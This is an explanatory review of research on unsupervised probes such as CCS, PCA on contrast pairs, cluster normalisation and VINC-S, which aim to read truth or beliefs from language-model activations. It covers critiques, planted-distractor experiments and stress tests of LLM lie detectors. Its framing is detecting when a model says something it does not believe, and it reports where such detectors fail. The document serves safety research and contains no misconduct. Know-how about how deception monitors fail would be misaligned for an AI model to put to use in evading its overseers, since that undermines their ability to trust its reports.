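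"Most people believe this" is a more worrying property, because a probe can apply it to both texts in the same way. Such a probe passes the consistency check whenever most people accept one of the two statements and reject the other. Requiring a probe to obey all the laws of probability would exclude some properties, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that it wouldn't come close to singling out truth. A person's beliefs could obey all of these laws even if many of the beliefs were false.

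Labels don't solve the problem either. On statements that people can label, "true" often coincides with "verifiable online", "socially acceptable to assert" or "believed by most Westerners". Choosing the training data carefully can remove some of these alternatives, but Levinstein and Herrmann don't think anyone can remove them all and still label every statement correctly.

### Whether models have beliefs to find

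Even an accurate probe might not be reading a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann compare such a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The uncle neither believes these forecasts nor trades on them. Following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, Levinstein and Herrmann would require a representation of truth to carry information about truth, to play a part in how the model does its task, and to be capable of being wrong. A probe's high accuracy is evidence only that the first requirement is met.

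Levinstein and Herrmann nevertheless reject two arguments that language models can't have beliefs at all. Bender and colleagues called a language model a "stochastic parrot", which puts words together without any model of the world. Shanahan argued that a system that only predicts words doesn't judge what is true. Levinstein and Herrmann answer that this confuses a goal with the means of reaching it. An investor may care only about profit, but she still needs beliefs about companies. In the same way, a model trained only to predict text might predict it better if it kept track of what is true.

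They consider it a largely empirical question whether models have beliefs, and don't claim that models must, because work on evolution describes conditions in which true beliefs bring no advantage or in which forming beliefs at all isn't worthwhile. The later version in *Philosophical Studies* discusses whether models have beliefs before presenting the tests on probes.

One experiment they propose is to describe an urn with six yellow balls and four purple ones, then apply a probe to the statement "The ball drawn is purple". The correct probability is 0.4, so the experiment could show whether a probe captures uncertainty and not only yes-or-no answers. CCS would be poorly suited to this test because its loss pushes outputs towards 0 and 1.

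### How many truth-like features a model has

Burns never claimed that consistency alone would identify the model's beliefs, since his argument allows for several truth-like features. A critic of the broader argument has to show that models represent too many truth-like features to list, or that nobody could tell which of them represents the model's own beliefs. It isn't enough to show that consistent functions exist or that one search found negation.

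Farquhar and colleagues argue that language models can represent a great many features, and that predicting text from the internet should reward a model for representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people, as well as various superstitions. They also expect powerful models to simulate other agents. A simulated agent's beliefs would satisfy much the same logical rules as the model's own, so adding more rules might not tell them apart. In a post about the work, Farquhar and colleagues were more than 95% confident that CCS is unlikely to be directly helpful for alignment, and 70% confident that the same is true of other unsupervised methods based on consistency.

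Burns and Farquhar are partly discussing different kinds of features. Burns's premise is about features that a model represents *consistently*, whereas Farquhar's examples are features that would be useful for some texts. A model might compute an astrologer's opinion only when the text makes it relevant, in which case both could be right. The number of features would then depend on the prompt, and Farquhar and colleagues see no principled way to choose a prompt.

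An experiment could test Burns's premise directly. Researchers would need statements on which several groups disagree, and separate evidence that the model knows which statements are true. They would repeat Burns's search without mentioning the groups in the prompt, keep the directions with a low loss on new contrast pairs, and compare each direction's answers with each group's opinions. The results would support Burns if the search kept finding only a few directions as researchers added groups, and one of them matched the truth even where every group was wrong. They would support Farquhar and colleagues if each new group brought a new direction that matched its opinions.

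Several directions can be noisy versions of the same feature, so counting them without comparing their answers would be misleading. Roger argues that many linear probes reach high accuracy, and contrasts this with Burns's claim that only a few bits would remain. But these probes are evidence of different beliefs only if their answers differ systematically.

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) prompted three language models to play characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist. They tested eight existing probes on 8,916 responses that people had checked. Many of the probes failed to flag falsehoods reliably, especially when both the correct and the incorrect answers came from the same character. This supports Huben's worry that role-play can interfere with a probe, but it doesn't settle how many viewpoints a model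 represents when the prompt doesn't ask for one.

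## Re-analyses of what produced the accuracy

CCS builds contrast pairs, subtracts the group means, and searches the activations for a direction with a low loss. Burns and his co-authors emphasized the loss because it encodes the rule that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. But Farquhar and his co-authors proved that a low loss is compatible with almost any set of answers, so it can't by itself explain why CCS answers so many questions correctly. From 2023 on, several researchers looked for the explanation by replacing the loss or leaving the probe untrained.

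### PCA on contrast differences

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a standard way to find the directions in which data varies most. Burns and colleagues applied it to contrast pairs as follows:

1. Compute the centred activations of both texts in each pair, as in CCS.
2. Subtract one from the other, which gives a difference $c_i = \tilde\phi(x_i^+) - \tilde\phi(x_i^-)$ for each question.
3. Find the direction $w$ of length 1 that makes the average of $(w \cdot c_i)^2$ as large as possible. The centred differences average zero, so this quantity is their variance along $w$.
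4. Put the questions with $w \cdot c_i > 0$ in one group and the rest in the other.

CCS also takes its answers from the sign of a weighted sum of $c_i$, so the two methods differ only in how they set the weights. Neither method determines which group has the answer "yes".

Suppose a network represents each token with two numbers, and the differences for four questions are (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). The variance is 4 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, so PCA picks the first coordinate and groups the first two questions together. PCA gets all four questions right if the first coordinate tracks truth, but only two if the second does, which is no better than guessing.

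Burns and colleagues saw a drawback in relying on variance. A network could shrink its activations along one direction and enlarge them again in the next layer without behaving differently. They therefore also tried a *bimodal search*, which looks for a direction along which the differences form two tight groups. It minimises the ratio of the variance within the groups to the total variance, so shrinking a direction has no effect. In the example, this ratio is zero for both coordinates, so the search couldn't distinguish them.

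Neither alternative uses the CCS loss, but both did nearly as well as CCS. The figures are average accuracies in per cent.

| Model | CCS | PCA | Bimodal search |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 62.1 | 64.6 | 62.6 |
| DeBERTa | 78.5 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| GPT-J | 61.7 | 59.9 | 60.7 |
| T5 | 71.5 | 66.7 | 69.7 |
| UnifiedQA | 82.1 | 78.3 | 79.3 |
| T0 | 77.6 | 58.9 | 76.7 |
| Mean without T0 | 71.2 | 69.2 | 69.8 |

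The paper's results on the misleading prefix include slightly different averages without the prefix for the same methods, 70.1% for PCA and 70.2% for the bimodal search. CCS leads by one or two points on either set of averages.

Scott Emmons drew attention to this comparison in May 2023. Farquhar and colleagues credit him with pointing out that the simpler approach is about 97–98% as effective as CCS, which suggests that contrast pairs and standard unsupervised learning account for much of CCS's accuracy. The percentages are ratios of average accuracy (69.2/71.2 and 69.8/71.2).

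These ratios make the methods look closer than they are, because guessing already scores 50%. PCA gets 91% as many points above 50% as CCS does, and the bimodal search gets 93%. The averages also exclude T0, on which PCA scored 19 points lower than CCS. T0 had trained on most of the datasets, which was a good reason to exclude it when comparing CCS with zero-shot answers. That reason does not apply when comparing CCS with PCA, because both use the same activations. With T0 included, CCS leads PCA by 4.8 points and the bimodal search by only 1.3. The bimodal search is therefore better evidence than PCA that the CCS loss adds little.

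The bimodal search also matched CCS with the misleading prefix. On UnifiedQA, where the prefix lowered calibrated zero-shot accuracy by 9.5 points, the bimodal search's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 83.4%, and PCA's fell only from 78.8% to 76.7%. So this result doesn't depend on the CCS loss either.

Burns and colleagues were encouraged by the success of PCA because it suggests that truth is salient and easy to find. Emmons's reading is compatible with that, but it changes what we should expect on harder questions. If CCS works because truth happens to be the largest remaining difference between the two texts, it should fail wherever something else differs more, and the logic of negation would not prevent this.

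### How PCA rewards consistency

Farquhar and colleagues write that PCA ignores the consistency of knowledge entirely. That goes too far. For one pair, let $a$ and $b$ be the weighted sums that a direction gives to the "yes" text and the "no" text. PCA looks for a direction with a large average $(a-b)^2$, and

$$(a-b)^2 = 2a^2 + 2b^2 - (a+b)^2.$$

The terms $2a^2$ and $2b^2$ are large when the texts get extreme scores, which corresponds roughly to confidence. The last term penalizes nonzero values of $a+b$. In a probe without a constant, the two probabilities add to one exactly when $a+b=0$, so this term penalizes inconsistency. Schouten and Bloem credit Belrose and her co-authors with showing in 2024 that the PCA objective splits into interpretable terms.

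The contrast pairs bring consistency into PCA. Subtracting one text's activation from the other's makes sense only if the feature we want takes opposite values in the two texts. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues had used the same method to find a direction for gender, a feature unrelated to truth. They applied PCA to differences between word embeddings, such as "she" minus "he".

But PCA tolerates inconsistency if the scores are large enough. A perfectly consistent pair with scores of 2 and −2 contributes 16 to the average, while a pair with scores of 5 and 0 contributes 25, even though a score of 0 doesn't classify a text as true or false.

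Farquhar and colleagues checked whether CCS and PCA also agree on individual answers. Two methods with accuracies $p$ and $q$ that made their mistakes independently would agree on a share

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

of yes-no questions, because they agree when both are right and when both are wrong. For accuracies of 80% and 75%, that is 65%. In every case they examined, averaging over ten CCS runs, CCS and PCA agreed more often than this. They conclude that the consistency condition doesn't do much.

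Beating this benchmark is weak evidence because some film reviews are harder to classify than others, and any two reasonable methods will tend to fail on the same ones. The agreement supports Emmons, but a better test would compare it with the agreement between CCS and an accurate method that works quite differently, such as zero-shot answering.

Schouten and Bloem found more direct evidence that the CCS loss itself pulls the probe towards what PCA finds. They measured how closely CCS directions align with the principal components of the activations on IMDB, a set of film reviews. With only the consistency loss, the directions barely aligned with the top components. Adding the confidence loss moved them closer, and with the confidence loss alone, their average cosine similarity to the first component was over 0.5. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions would have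 a similarity close to zero.

### Untrained probes and repeated searches

Roger's *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* tested probes left at their random starting weights. The experiments used UnifiedQA and GPT-J, and only datasets on which a supervised probe was at least 90% accurate. On some easy datasets, the untrained probes averaged 75% accuracy.

An arbitrary direction typically splits the questions into two groups that match the correct answers three-quarters of the time, although this figure depends on scoring each probe in its better orientation. This happens before any search, so the contrast pairs must already make truth a large part of the difference between the texts.

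In a reply to the post, one of the CCS authors found this interesting but doubted that it would hold for most models and datasets. The author also rightly pointed out that raising accuracy from 75% to 95% cuts the number of errors by a factor of five. Searching for a good direction matters a great deal even when using contrast pairs, but PCA and the bimodal search can also achieve most of that improvement.

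Roger also measured the CCS loss on questions the probes hadn't trained on. A probe that gives every text a probability of 0.4 has a loss of $(0.8-1)^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.2$, and the trained probes' loss was sometimes higher. The probes often rated both texts of a new pair as true, or both as false. They still answered most questions correctly, because they usually gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one. If consistency produced the accuracy, we would expect probes this inconsistent to be less accurate.

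The author replied that accuracy matters more than the loss, and that researchers can add the questions they care about to the training data, since CCS needs no labels. But adding them would only hide the problem, because a linear probe can memorise a few hundred training pairs. Roger recommends using more data or stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights.

Roger tested whether CCS picks out one special direction by running it repeatedly, with each new probe at right angles to all the earlier ones. Nora Belrose suggested the idea. When Roger trained the probes on all the datasets together, average accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds. On UnifiedQA, it went from 92% in the first round to 91% in the second. Roger concludes that there are at least 20 candidates for the model's beliefs. Because combinations of good probes are often good probes too, choosing among them would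 take at least 20 bits, rather than the one to three that Burns usually imagined.

This conclusion doesn't follow, because probes at right angles to each other can give the same answers. Suppose every true text has the activation (1, 1, …, 1) and every false one has (−1, −1, …, −1). Each coordinate is then a perfect probe, and all the coordinates are at right angles. The reply suggested that something similar was going on, and asked how many of the probes were *functionally* different. Their accuracies limit how different they can be. A probe that is right 92% of the time and one that is right 91% of the time can disagree on at most 17% of the questions, the sum of their error rates.

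Another of Roger's experiments suggests that the probes rely on a single feature. Roger found the direction from the average activation of false texts to the average activation of true ones, and removed the activations' component along it. The accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes then fell to about 50%. So one direction carries all the information about truth that a linear probe can use, and CCS finds only part of it. A single CCS probe trained on all the datasets also did about as well as separate probes for each, which suggests that the datasets share a feature. Roger says it isn't clear whether that feature has anything to do with what the model believes.

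### What happens when most answers are "no"

If most of the accuracy comes from the contrast pairs, it matters how they could fail. In 2023, Angsten and Hays tried to replicate the CCS paper and noticed that it used only balanced datasets. Their post, *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, examines what happens when most answers in a dataset are the same, in which case subtracting the group means also removes some of the effect of truth.

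Suppose three questions have the answers "yes", "no" and "no", and their differences along the truth direction before centring are +2, −0.5 and −4. All three signs are right. The mean is about −0.83, and subtracting it gives +2.83, +0.33 and −3.17. The second question now has the wrong sign, so even a search that found exactly the right direction would score only 67%.

Angsten and Hays then discarded some of the "yes" or "no" questions from the original datasets to test the effect of an uneven split. Performance fell considerably on IMDB once the split reached 20% to 80%, but on RTE, a dataset about whether one text implies another, it did so only at 10% to 90%. CCS was surprisingly robust on some datasets. Both accuracy and AUROC fell on IMDB, so a badly placed cut-off wasn't the only problem.

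The questions that matter most for safety may be among the least balanced. Angsten and Hays give the example of asking whether an AI's proposed plan would be catastrophic for humanity, where one hopes the answer is nearly always "no". PCA and the bimodal search use the same centred pairs, so they have the same weakness. Researchers returned to this weakness in 2026 with newer unsupervised methods.

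### Consistency relative to variance

Fry and colleagues kept the idea of consistency but changed how CCS measures it. Their *Midpoint-Displacement loss* uses the sum and the difference of the two activations in a pair and doesn't need to treat the scores as probabilities. At one value of its adjustable setting, it produced probes with weights very similar to those of CCS. At another value, it reached a higher test accuracy, though this result is tentative. If it holds up, the balance that CCS strikes between consistency and confidence is not the best one.

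Schouten and Bloem argue that the sum should be small *relative* to how much the activations vary along the same direction. Without that condition, any direction with little variation looks consistent. They propose two measures of this *relative contrast consistency*. One compares the variance of the sums with the ordinary variance by subtraction, and the other does so by division:

$$\sum_i (a_i+b_i)^2 - \sum_i (a_i^2 + b_i^2) = \sum_i 2a_i b_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\sum_i (a_i+b_i)^2}{\sum_i (a_i^2+b_i^2)}.$$

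Lower values are better for both measures. The following table gives the per-pair value of each measure for three directions, assuming that every pair gets the scores shown, with the signs reversed for half the questions.

| Scores of the two texts | CCS consistency loss (lower is better) | PCA (higher is better) | Subtraction (lower is better) | Division (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
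| 2 and −2 | 0 | 16 | −8 | 0 |
| 5 and 0 | 0.24 | 25 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 and 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 1.8 |

Of the three pairs of scores, only 2 and −2 show a real contrast. The consistency loss alone barely distinguishes this pair from 0.1 and 0.05, and PCA ranks 5 and 0 above it. Both new measures rank 2 and −2 first.

Finding the best direction is now an *eigenvalue problem*. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches, shrinks or reverses without otherwise turning it, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. If $X^+$ and $X^-$ are tables whose rows are the centred activations of the "yes" and "no" texts, the subtraction measure leads to

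$$\left(X^{+\top}X^- + X^{-\top}X^+\right) n = \lambda n.$$

For an eigenvector $n$ of length 1, $\lambda$ is exactly the sum of $2a_ib_i$, so the best direction is the eigenvector with the lowest eigenvalue. Standard linear algebra finds it exactly, without random starting weights or repeated runs. PCA is an eigenvalue problem too. In this notation, it uses the matrix

$$X^{+\top}X^+ + X^{-\top}X^- - \left(X^{+\top}X^- + X^{-\top}X^+\right),$$

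so Schouten and Bloem's subtraction method is PCA on contrast differences without the first two terms, which reward variance whether or not the two texts contrast.

How much this matters depends on which token the probe reads. Schouten and Bloem tested nine datasets on layer 16 of Llama-2-7B, reading either the answer word itself or the full stop after it. Averaging their results over the datasets gives these accuracies in per cent:

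| Token | CCS (median of 30 runs) | PCA | Subtraction | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 84.0 | 82.2 | 83.0 | 82.1 |
| Full stop | 83.6 | 68.9 | 83.9 | 83.7 |

All four methods have similar accuracy at the answer word, as they did in the original paper. PCA falls behind at the full stop because it scored 51%, 53% and 56% on three datasets where the other methods scored over 90%. Schouten and Bloem think it probably found a direction with a high overall variance on those datasets. Emmons's reading therefore holds where the texts end with the answer, as they did in Burns and colleagues' experiments, but not in general.

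The choice of token can hurt CCS as well. When Roger added "That's right!" after the answer, CCS became much less accurate on the last layer of GPT-J, but supervised probes did not. Reading the activations eight layers earlier worked better.

The new methods don't beat CCS where it works. On SNLI, with the answer word, CCS had a median accuracy of 86%, compared with 82% for subtraction and 73% for division. The new methods' advantage is that each gives a single result, while CCS's accuracy on that dataset ranged from 49% to 90%.

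They also return a full list of directions with their eigenvalues. If the pairs differ in a single feature, one eigenvalue should stand out. One did for Amazon reviews, on which CCS is reliable. On the datasets where CCS gives erratic results, the eigenvalues were more evenly spread, which suggests that the texts in each pair differ in several ways. Schouten and Bloem deliberately created such a case with four versions of each statement about a city: the right or the wrong country, with or without "not". The leading direction separated true statements from false ones, and another separated negated statements from plain ones.

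Schouten and Bloem's method found two large eigenvalues for COPA, a dataset about plausible causes and effects. The direction that scored best on the consistency measure predicted the correct answer about half the time. They looked at the examples with the most extreme scores and found that this direction tracked whether an answer described something pleasant. After "The host served dinner to his guests", for instance, "His guests went hungry" scored 3.2 and "His guests were gracious" scored −2.3. The direction with the second-largest eigenvalue predicted the correct answer 70% of the time, slightly better than the best CCS run.

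Consistency, measured properly, is a better guide than variance to the features in which paired texts differ. This supports part of the idea behind CCS, but not the claim that the most consistent feature will be truth. On COPA the most consistent feature was sentiment, and Schouten and Bloem had to read the examples and check the answer key to find out what each direction represented.

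## Experiments that add a competing feature

The sentiment that Schouten and Bloem found in COPA was there by accident. In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues had made such cases easier to recognise by planting a feature in the data themselves. The feature had no connection to the correct answers, so they could measure whether an unsupervised probe tracked the feature or the answers. They had started out optimistic, and their post about the work says they spent a lot of time trying to build a deception detector that would compare a model's claims with what CCS found in its activations.

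They used three language models. T5-11B is one of the models that Burns and colleagues tested, and T5-FLAN-XXL is a version of it trained further to follow instructions. Chinchilla-70B generates text one token at a time, and they read its activations at layer 30 of 80. Each experiment compared a default prompt with a modified one. The unsupervised methods were CCS, PCA on contrast differences, and k-means, which sorts the same differences into two clusters.

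They ran each method with 50 random seeds and reported all the results, whereas Burns and colleagues kept only the run with the lowest loss. The spread therefore includes probes that someone following the original procedure would have thrown away.

### Two random words

The first experiment used IMDB film reviews. Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" to the end of both texts in a random half of the contrast pairs, and "Shed" to the end of both texts in the other half. A text might end with "positive. Banana".

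All three methods classified the reviews well on Chinchilla with the default prompt, but their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50% with the added words. PCA and k-means mostly predicted the added word. The CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, split into two groups, and a substantial number predicted the word with 100% accuracy.

It isn't obvious how a probe could use the word at all, since both texts of a pair end in the same one. A reader raised this under the post. One of Farquhar's co-authors replied that the probe had learned the XOR of the added word and the label, as in their first theorem. Suppose the model has a coordinate for this combination:

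| End of the text | Coordinate |
|---|---|
| positive. Banana | +1 |
| negative. Banana | −1 |
| positive. Shed | −1 |
| negative. Shed | +1 |

Half of the "positive" texts have +1 and half have −1, and the same is true of the "negative" texts, so both group means are zero and subtracting them changes nothing. The difference between the two texts of a pair is +2 for every Banana review and −2 for every Shed review, the kind of pattern that both CCS and PCA look for. The co-author said that visualisations left out of the paper showed this structure, and guessed that without the subtraction nearly all the probes would just have detected the label.

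The results on other data were less uniform. BoolQ, a set of yes-no questions about a passage, gave roughly the same pattern, although accuracy on Chinchilla was not high even with the default prompt. On DBpedia, where the task is to pick the topic of an encyclopedia entry, the correct choice was more prominent in Chinchilla's activations than the added word. PCA and k-means found the correct choice, while CCS sometimes found the correct choice and sometimes the added word. T5-FLAN-XXL was less affected by the extra words than the other models, though some of its CCS probes still learned them. So the methods found the truth in some cases, when it was the larger of the two differences, which fits Emmons's reading better than a uniform failure would have.

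On T5-11B, every unsupervised method was near chance on DBpedia even though logistic regression solved the task. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the information was there but not prominent enough. Their evidence is weak because they report logistic regression's accuracy on its own training data, which a linear probe with many weights can memorise.

### An opinion stated in the prompt

Real reviews don't end in "Banana", so the second experiment used a more natural feature, the opinion of a character called Alice. The modified prompt describes her as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. The review is followed by a statement that Alice thinks it is positive or negative, and then by the question "What do you think?" The two texts in each pair end in "I think it is positive" and "I think it is negative". Farquhar and colleagues chose Alice's opinion at random, so she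 was right about half the time.

On Chinchilla, the unsupervised probes accurately predicted Alice's opinion but failed to predict the sentiment of the review, and the CCS probes no longer split into two groups. This happened at every layer tested. One mention of Alice's view was enough to produce the effect in Chinchilla and T5-11B. It was not enough for T5-FLAN-XXL, so its prompts stated her view five times in different words, and its CCS probes still split into two groups.

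Farquhar and colleagues warn in a footnote that they don't know whether the probes had found the belief of a simulated person. If Alice thinks the review is positive, the text that ends in "positive" repeats her word and the other text doesn't. A probe that only detected whether the two words were the same would therefore answer "positive" exactly when Alice does. This data can't separate the two explanations, because Alice always states her view in one of the two label words.

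Another possible explanation, given the prompt's wording, is that the probe tracks which ending the model predicts. If everyone copies Alice, "I think it is positive" is the more likely ending whenever she thinks so. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) provides a little evidence against this by repeating the experiment on six smaller models. One of them, Phi-3, answered 93% of the reviews correctly without Alice's opinion and 92% with it, so it can't have been copying her. Four of the other five scored below 60% even without her opinion, too low for a comparison to show much.

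### An opinion left for the model to infer

In the third experiment, the prompt shows Alice classifying the topics of three texts, then presents a fourth text with two possible topics. Alice never gives her opinion on the fourth. In the default version, she classifies all three examples correctly. In the modified version, she gets the album right but both companies wrong, and the prompt explains that she is an anti-capitalist who avoids saying "Company". Half of the test questions are about companies.

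Farquhar and colleagues oriented each probe using only the questions on other topics. If they had included the company questions, they might have reversed a probe that got those wrong and missed the effect. On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's answer on companies instead of the correct one. These probes still did well on the other topics, so they hadn't simply failed at the task. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct answer on companies, but a plot of the activations showed four clusters, divided by the correct choice and by whether the topic was a company. Farquhar and colleagues infer that these methods could also have picked up Alice's habit.

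This result avoids the problem of matching words, but it has a different problem with the sentence that the probe has to judge. Both texts of each pair end with a statement about what Alice says, such as `Alice says "Choice 2"`. In the modified prompt, the true statement about Alice names the wrong topic. A probe that perfectly detected whether the statement was true would therefore have matched Alice on companies and counted as a failure.

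The effect also appeared on only one of the three models. On T5-FLAN-XXL, accuracy stayed high for both kinds of topic. On T5-11B, CCS scored about 60% on the other topics and much better on companies with either prompt, which suggests that its probes mostly detected whether a text was about a company.

Laurito and colleagues tried to replicate the experiment on three smaller models and couldn't. On Mistral-7B, most CCS probes were accurate in every condition, and none came close to 0% on companies, as a probe that followed Alice would. PCA got 100% of the companies right with the modified prompt. They think the likeliest reason is that a smaller model represents Alice's bias less clearly. But the bias strongly affected what the models answered. These are the percentages of questions on which their own zero-shot answers named the correct topic:

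| Model | Companies, default | Companies, modified | Other topics, default | Other topics, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 96 | 39 | 98 | 62 |
| Llama-3-8B | 97 | 17 | 98 | 53 |
| Phi-2 | 98 | 39 | 94 | 90 |

So on Mistral-7B the probes kept giving the correct topic when the model's own answers usually didn't. Burns and colleagues had hoped to demonstrate this behaviour with their misleading prefix, but the answers changed far more here. Some of that change is probably due to confusion rather than imitation of Alice, since Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B also got much worse on topics that she answers correctly.

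### Three ordinary prompts

The fourth experiment varied the prompt instead of adding a competing feature. Farquhar and colleagues took questions from TruthfulQA, added a true or a false answer to each, and asked whether the answer was true. They compared this default prompt with two others a researcher might reasonably choose. One says that Professor Smith was instructed to read each question literally, research it carefully and avoid common myths. The other gives the same instructions without mentioning the professor.

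On Chinchilla, all three methods did worse with the default prompt than with either alternative, and the gap was largest for PCA and k-means. The alternative without the professor also improved results, so the professor wasn't the cause. On the two T5 models, the differences between prompts were less consistent, and most results on T5-11B were at chance.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that if the methods detected knowledge, an instruction to read questions literally shouldn't affect the results. Burns could reply that it should, because in his argument about GPT-n, a model may need a suitable prompt to connect what it knows to the sentence it is given. On this view, the literal prompt makes the model evaluate the answer, while the default prompt leaves less for the probe to detect.

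Laurito and colleagues provide numbers that bear on this. They considered many TruthfulQA questions ambiguous, and in their own test on it the results varied too much for a conclusion. They therefore used CommonClaim, a set of true and false claims. The figures are average accuracies in per cent on Mistral-7B:

| Method | Default | Literal | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 66 | 73 | 76 |
| PCA | 66 | 79 | 79 |
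| Supervised logistic regression | 81 | 81 | 81 |

The supervised probe does equally well with all three prompts, so on this dataset, at least, the model still evaluated the claims in a form that a linear probe could read when given the default prompt. The prompt seems to have changed how prominent that information was. A researcher without labels could not have known that the default was the worst choice.

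### What a planted feature can show

The experiments with Banana and Alice show that CCS, PCA and k-means don't select specifically for knowledge. With the same reviews and the same model, adding a few words made the probes track something else. No theoretical argument about which probes training tends to find can refute this result, because training did find these linear probes.

These experiments can't show how often a feature this strong occurs in unmodified data, so the fall to 50% is not an estimate of what would happen on ordinary questions. The planted words were about as favourable to the critics as possible. They were binary, divided the data exactly in half, and came at or near the end of the text, where the researchers read the activations. Farquhar's co-author noted in the discussion that the planted feature has to be clean, because otherwise PCA may pick up some other source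 of variation.

Farquhar and colleagues reply that researchers don't always know which features their data contain. For example, the questions might happen to begin with "What" or "Why". More worryingly, the researchers' wording of a question might rest on a misunderstanding they haven't noticed. COPA's pleasant and unpleasant endings are a naturally occurring example of the first problem. Canavan and colleagues later tested newer methods on datasets with richer competing features.

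Farquhar and colleagues tried and failed to find a more natural case. They wrote statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, and checked whether CCS found those beliefs. They mostly got inconsistent probes with low accuracy. They list several possible reasons, including a bug, a model too weak to detect the pattern, and the chance that their hypothesis was wrong. Most of them still gave the hypothesis a 90% to 95% chance of being true, and one gave it 75%, but they say the result lowered their confidence. This was their most direct search for another group's beliefs, so the evidence that CCS finds such beliefs in practice comes mainly from the Alice experiment.

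Farquhar and colleagues thank Burns in the acknowledgements for discussion and comments on drafts, but they don't report what he thought of the paper. His earlier argument is compatible with the Alice result, since her opinion could be one of several truth-like features and the prompts call for it. Farquhar and colleagues did not test his plan of repeating the search to find the other features.

The random words are harder for Barnes to account for. A probe that detects "Banana" is equally confident on every question, however hard, so it would pass his test.

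### Normalising within clusters

Laurito and colleagues proposed removing strong distracting features before fitting the probe. Their *cluster normalisation* changes only the step in which CCS subtracts the means:

1. Average the activations of the two texts in each pair.
2. Sort these averages into clusters with an algorithm that decides for itself how many there are.
3. Within each cluster, subtract the mean of the "yes" texts from the "yes" texts and the mean of the "no" texts from the "no" texts, and divide each group by its standard deviation.
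4. Fit CCS or PCA to the result.

In the example with the added words, the clusters should separate Banana reviews from Shed reviews. In the Banana cluster, the XOR coordinate is +1 for every "positive" text, so subtracting the mean, which is also +1, leaves zero. The effect of truth remains because the cluster contains both positive and negative reviews.

Laurito and colleagues cluster the averages so that truth won't determine the clusters. If truth adds $v$ to the activations for one text of a pair and subtracts $v$ from those for the other, $v$ cancels in the average. They acknowledge that the method relies on the average containing no information related to knowledge. For film reviews this assumption can't be strictly true, because both texts contain the same review and the model can represent its sentiment in both.

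Suppose the differences between paired texts contain an effect of truth and an effect of the added word, each with size 2, and that both kinds of review and both words are equally common. What remains then depends on how the algorithm divides the data:

| Clusters divide the reviews by | Remaining effect of truth | Remaining effect of the added word |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary CCS) | ±2 | ±2 |
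| Added word | ±2 | 0 |
| Sentiment | 0 | ±2 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

If the clusters followed sentiment, every review in a cluster would have the same correct answer, and the method would remove the truth and keep the distraction. Farquhar's co-author had anticipated this difficulty. Truth is itself an XOR, so he couldn't see how more normalisation would remove the unwanted XOR without breaking the intended one. Cluster normalisation works when the distraction dominates the clusters and each cluster contains a mix of correct answers. Checking either condition directly requires labels.

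The conditions seem to have held well enough in tests by Laurito and colleagues. They used the film reviews on Mistral-7B, with random words from a large list instead of only "Banana" and "Shed", and scored the probes on reviews left out of training. The figures are average accuracies on sentiment, in per cent.

| Planted feature | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Supervised ceiling |
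|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Random words | PCA | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| Alice's stated opinion | PCA | 68 | 69 | 85 |

The ceiling was measured on new reviews, so it also confirms that the sentiment stayed readable despite the distraction. Cluster normalisation recovered much of the accuracy lost with random words. With Alice's opinion, it helped CCS but hardly changed PCA. Across the six models, the gains were generally smaller with Alice than with random words, and on Phi-2 cluster normalisation made the probes worse.

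The original failure was also milder than in Farquhar's experiments. Laurito and colleagues report that Alice's opinion influenced only a few of the CCS probes on Mistral-7B. Since the average accuracy on sentiment was 56%, many of the other probes apparently tracked neither her opinion nor the review's sentiment.

With the three ordinary prompts, cluster normalisation changed no average by more than one percentage point. Laurito and colleagues explain that there was no distracting feature to remove. They say that their method does not distinguish a model's knowledge from knowledge the model simulates.

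### Agreement between paraphrases

Another repair requires a probe for truth to give a statement and its rewording about the same score, since if one is true, the other should be too. In 2023, a team at EleutherAI and elsewhere, including Belrose and Laurito, built this condition into a method called VINC-S (variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision), which they published in 2024.

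The researcher writes several paraphrases of each statement and of its negation. For a given direction, let $a_i$ be the average score over the paraphrases of statement $i$, and $b_i$ the average over the paraphrases of its negation. VINC-S looks for the direction of length 1 that maximises

$$\alpha\left[\mathrm{Var}(a) + \mathrm{Var}(b)\right] - 2\gamma\,\mathrm{Cov}(a,b) - \beta V + \sigma S.$$

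The first term rewards large variation in the scores, and the second rewards giving a statement and its negation opposite scores. $V$ is the average variance of the scores among paraphrases of the same text. $S$ measures how far apart the direction puts known true and false statements, if there are any labels. The researcher chooses the four weights. Setting $\alpha = \gamma$ and the other two weights to zero gives PCA on contrast differences. As with PCA, the best direction is an eigenvector, and its sign has to come from labelled examples.

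Suppose one direction gives three paraphrases the scores 2, 2 and 2, and another gives them 4, 0 and 2. The averages are equal, but the variance is 0 for the first and about 2.7 for the second, so VINC-S penalizes the second. This penalty should help VINC-S avoid features of the wording. For example, if some paraphrases of a question begin with "What" and others don't, VINC-S will penalize a direction that depends on the first word.

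Checking that a probe's scores agree across paraphrases does not rule out a feature that all the paraphrases share. If every version of a review ended in "Banana", a probe that detected that word would give them all the same score. A probe that tracked a person's opinion would usually pass too, because people tend to give the same answer when someone rewords the question.

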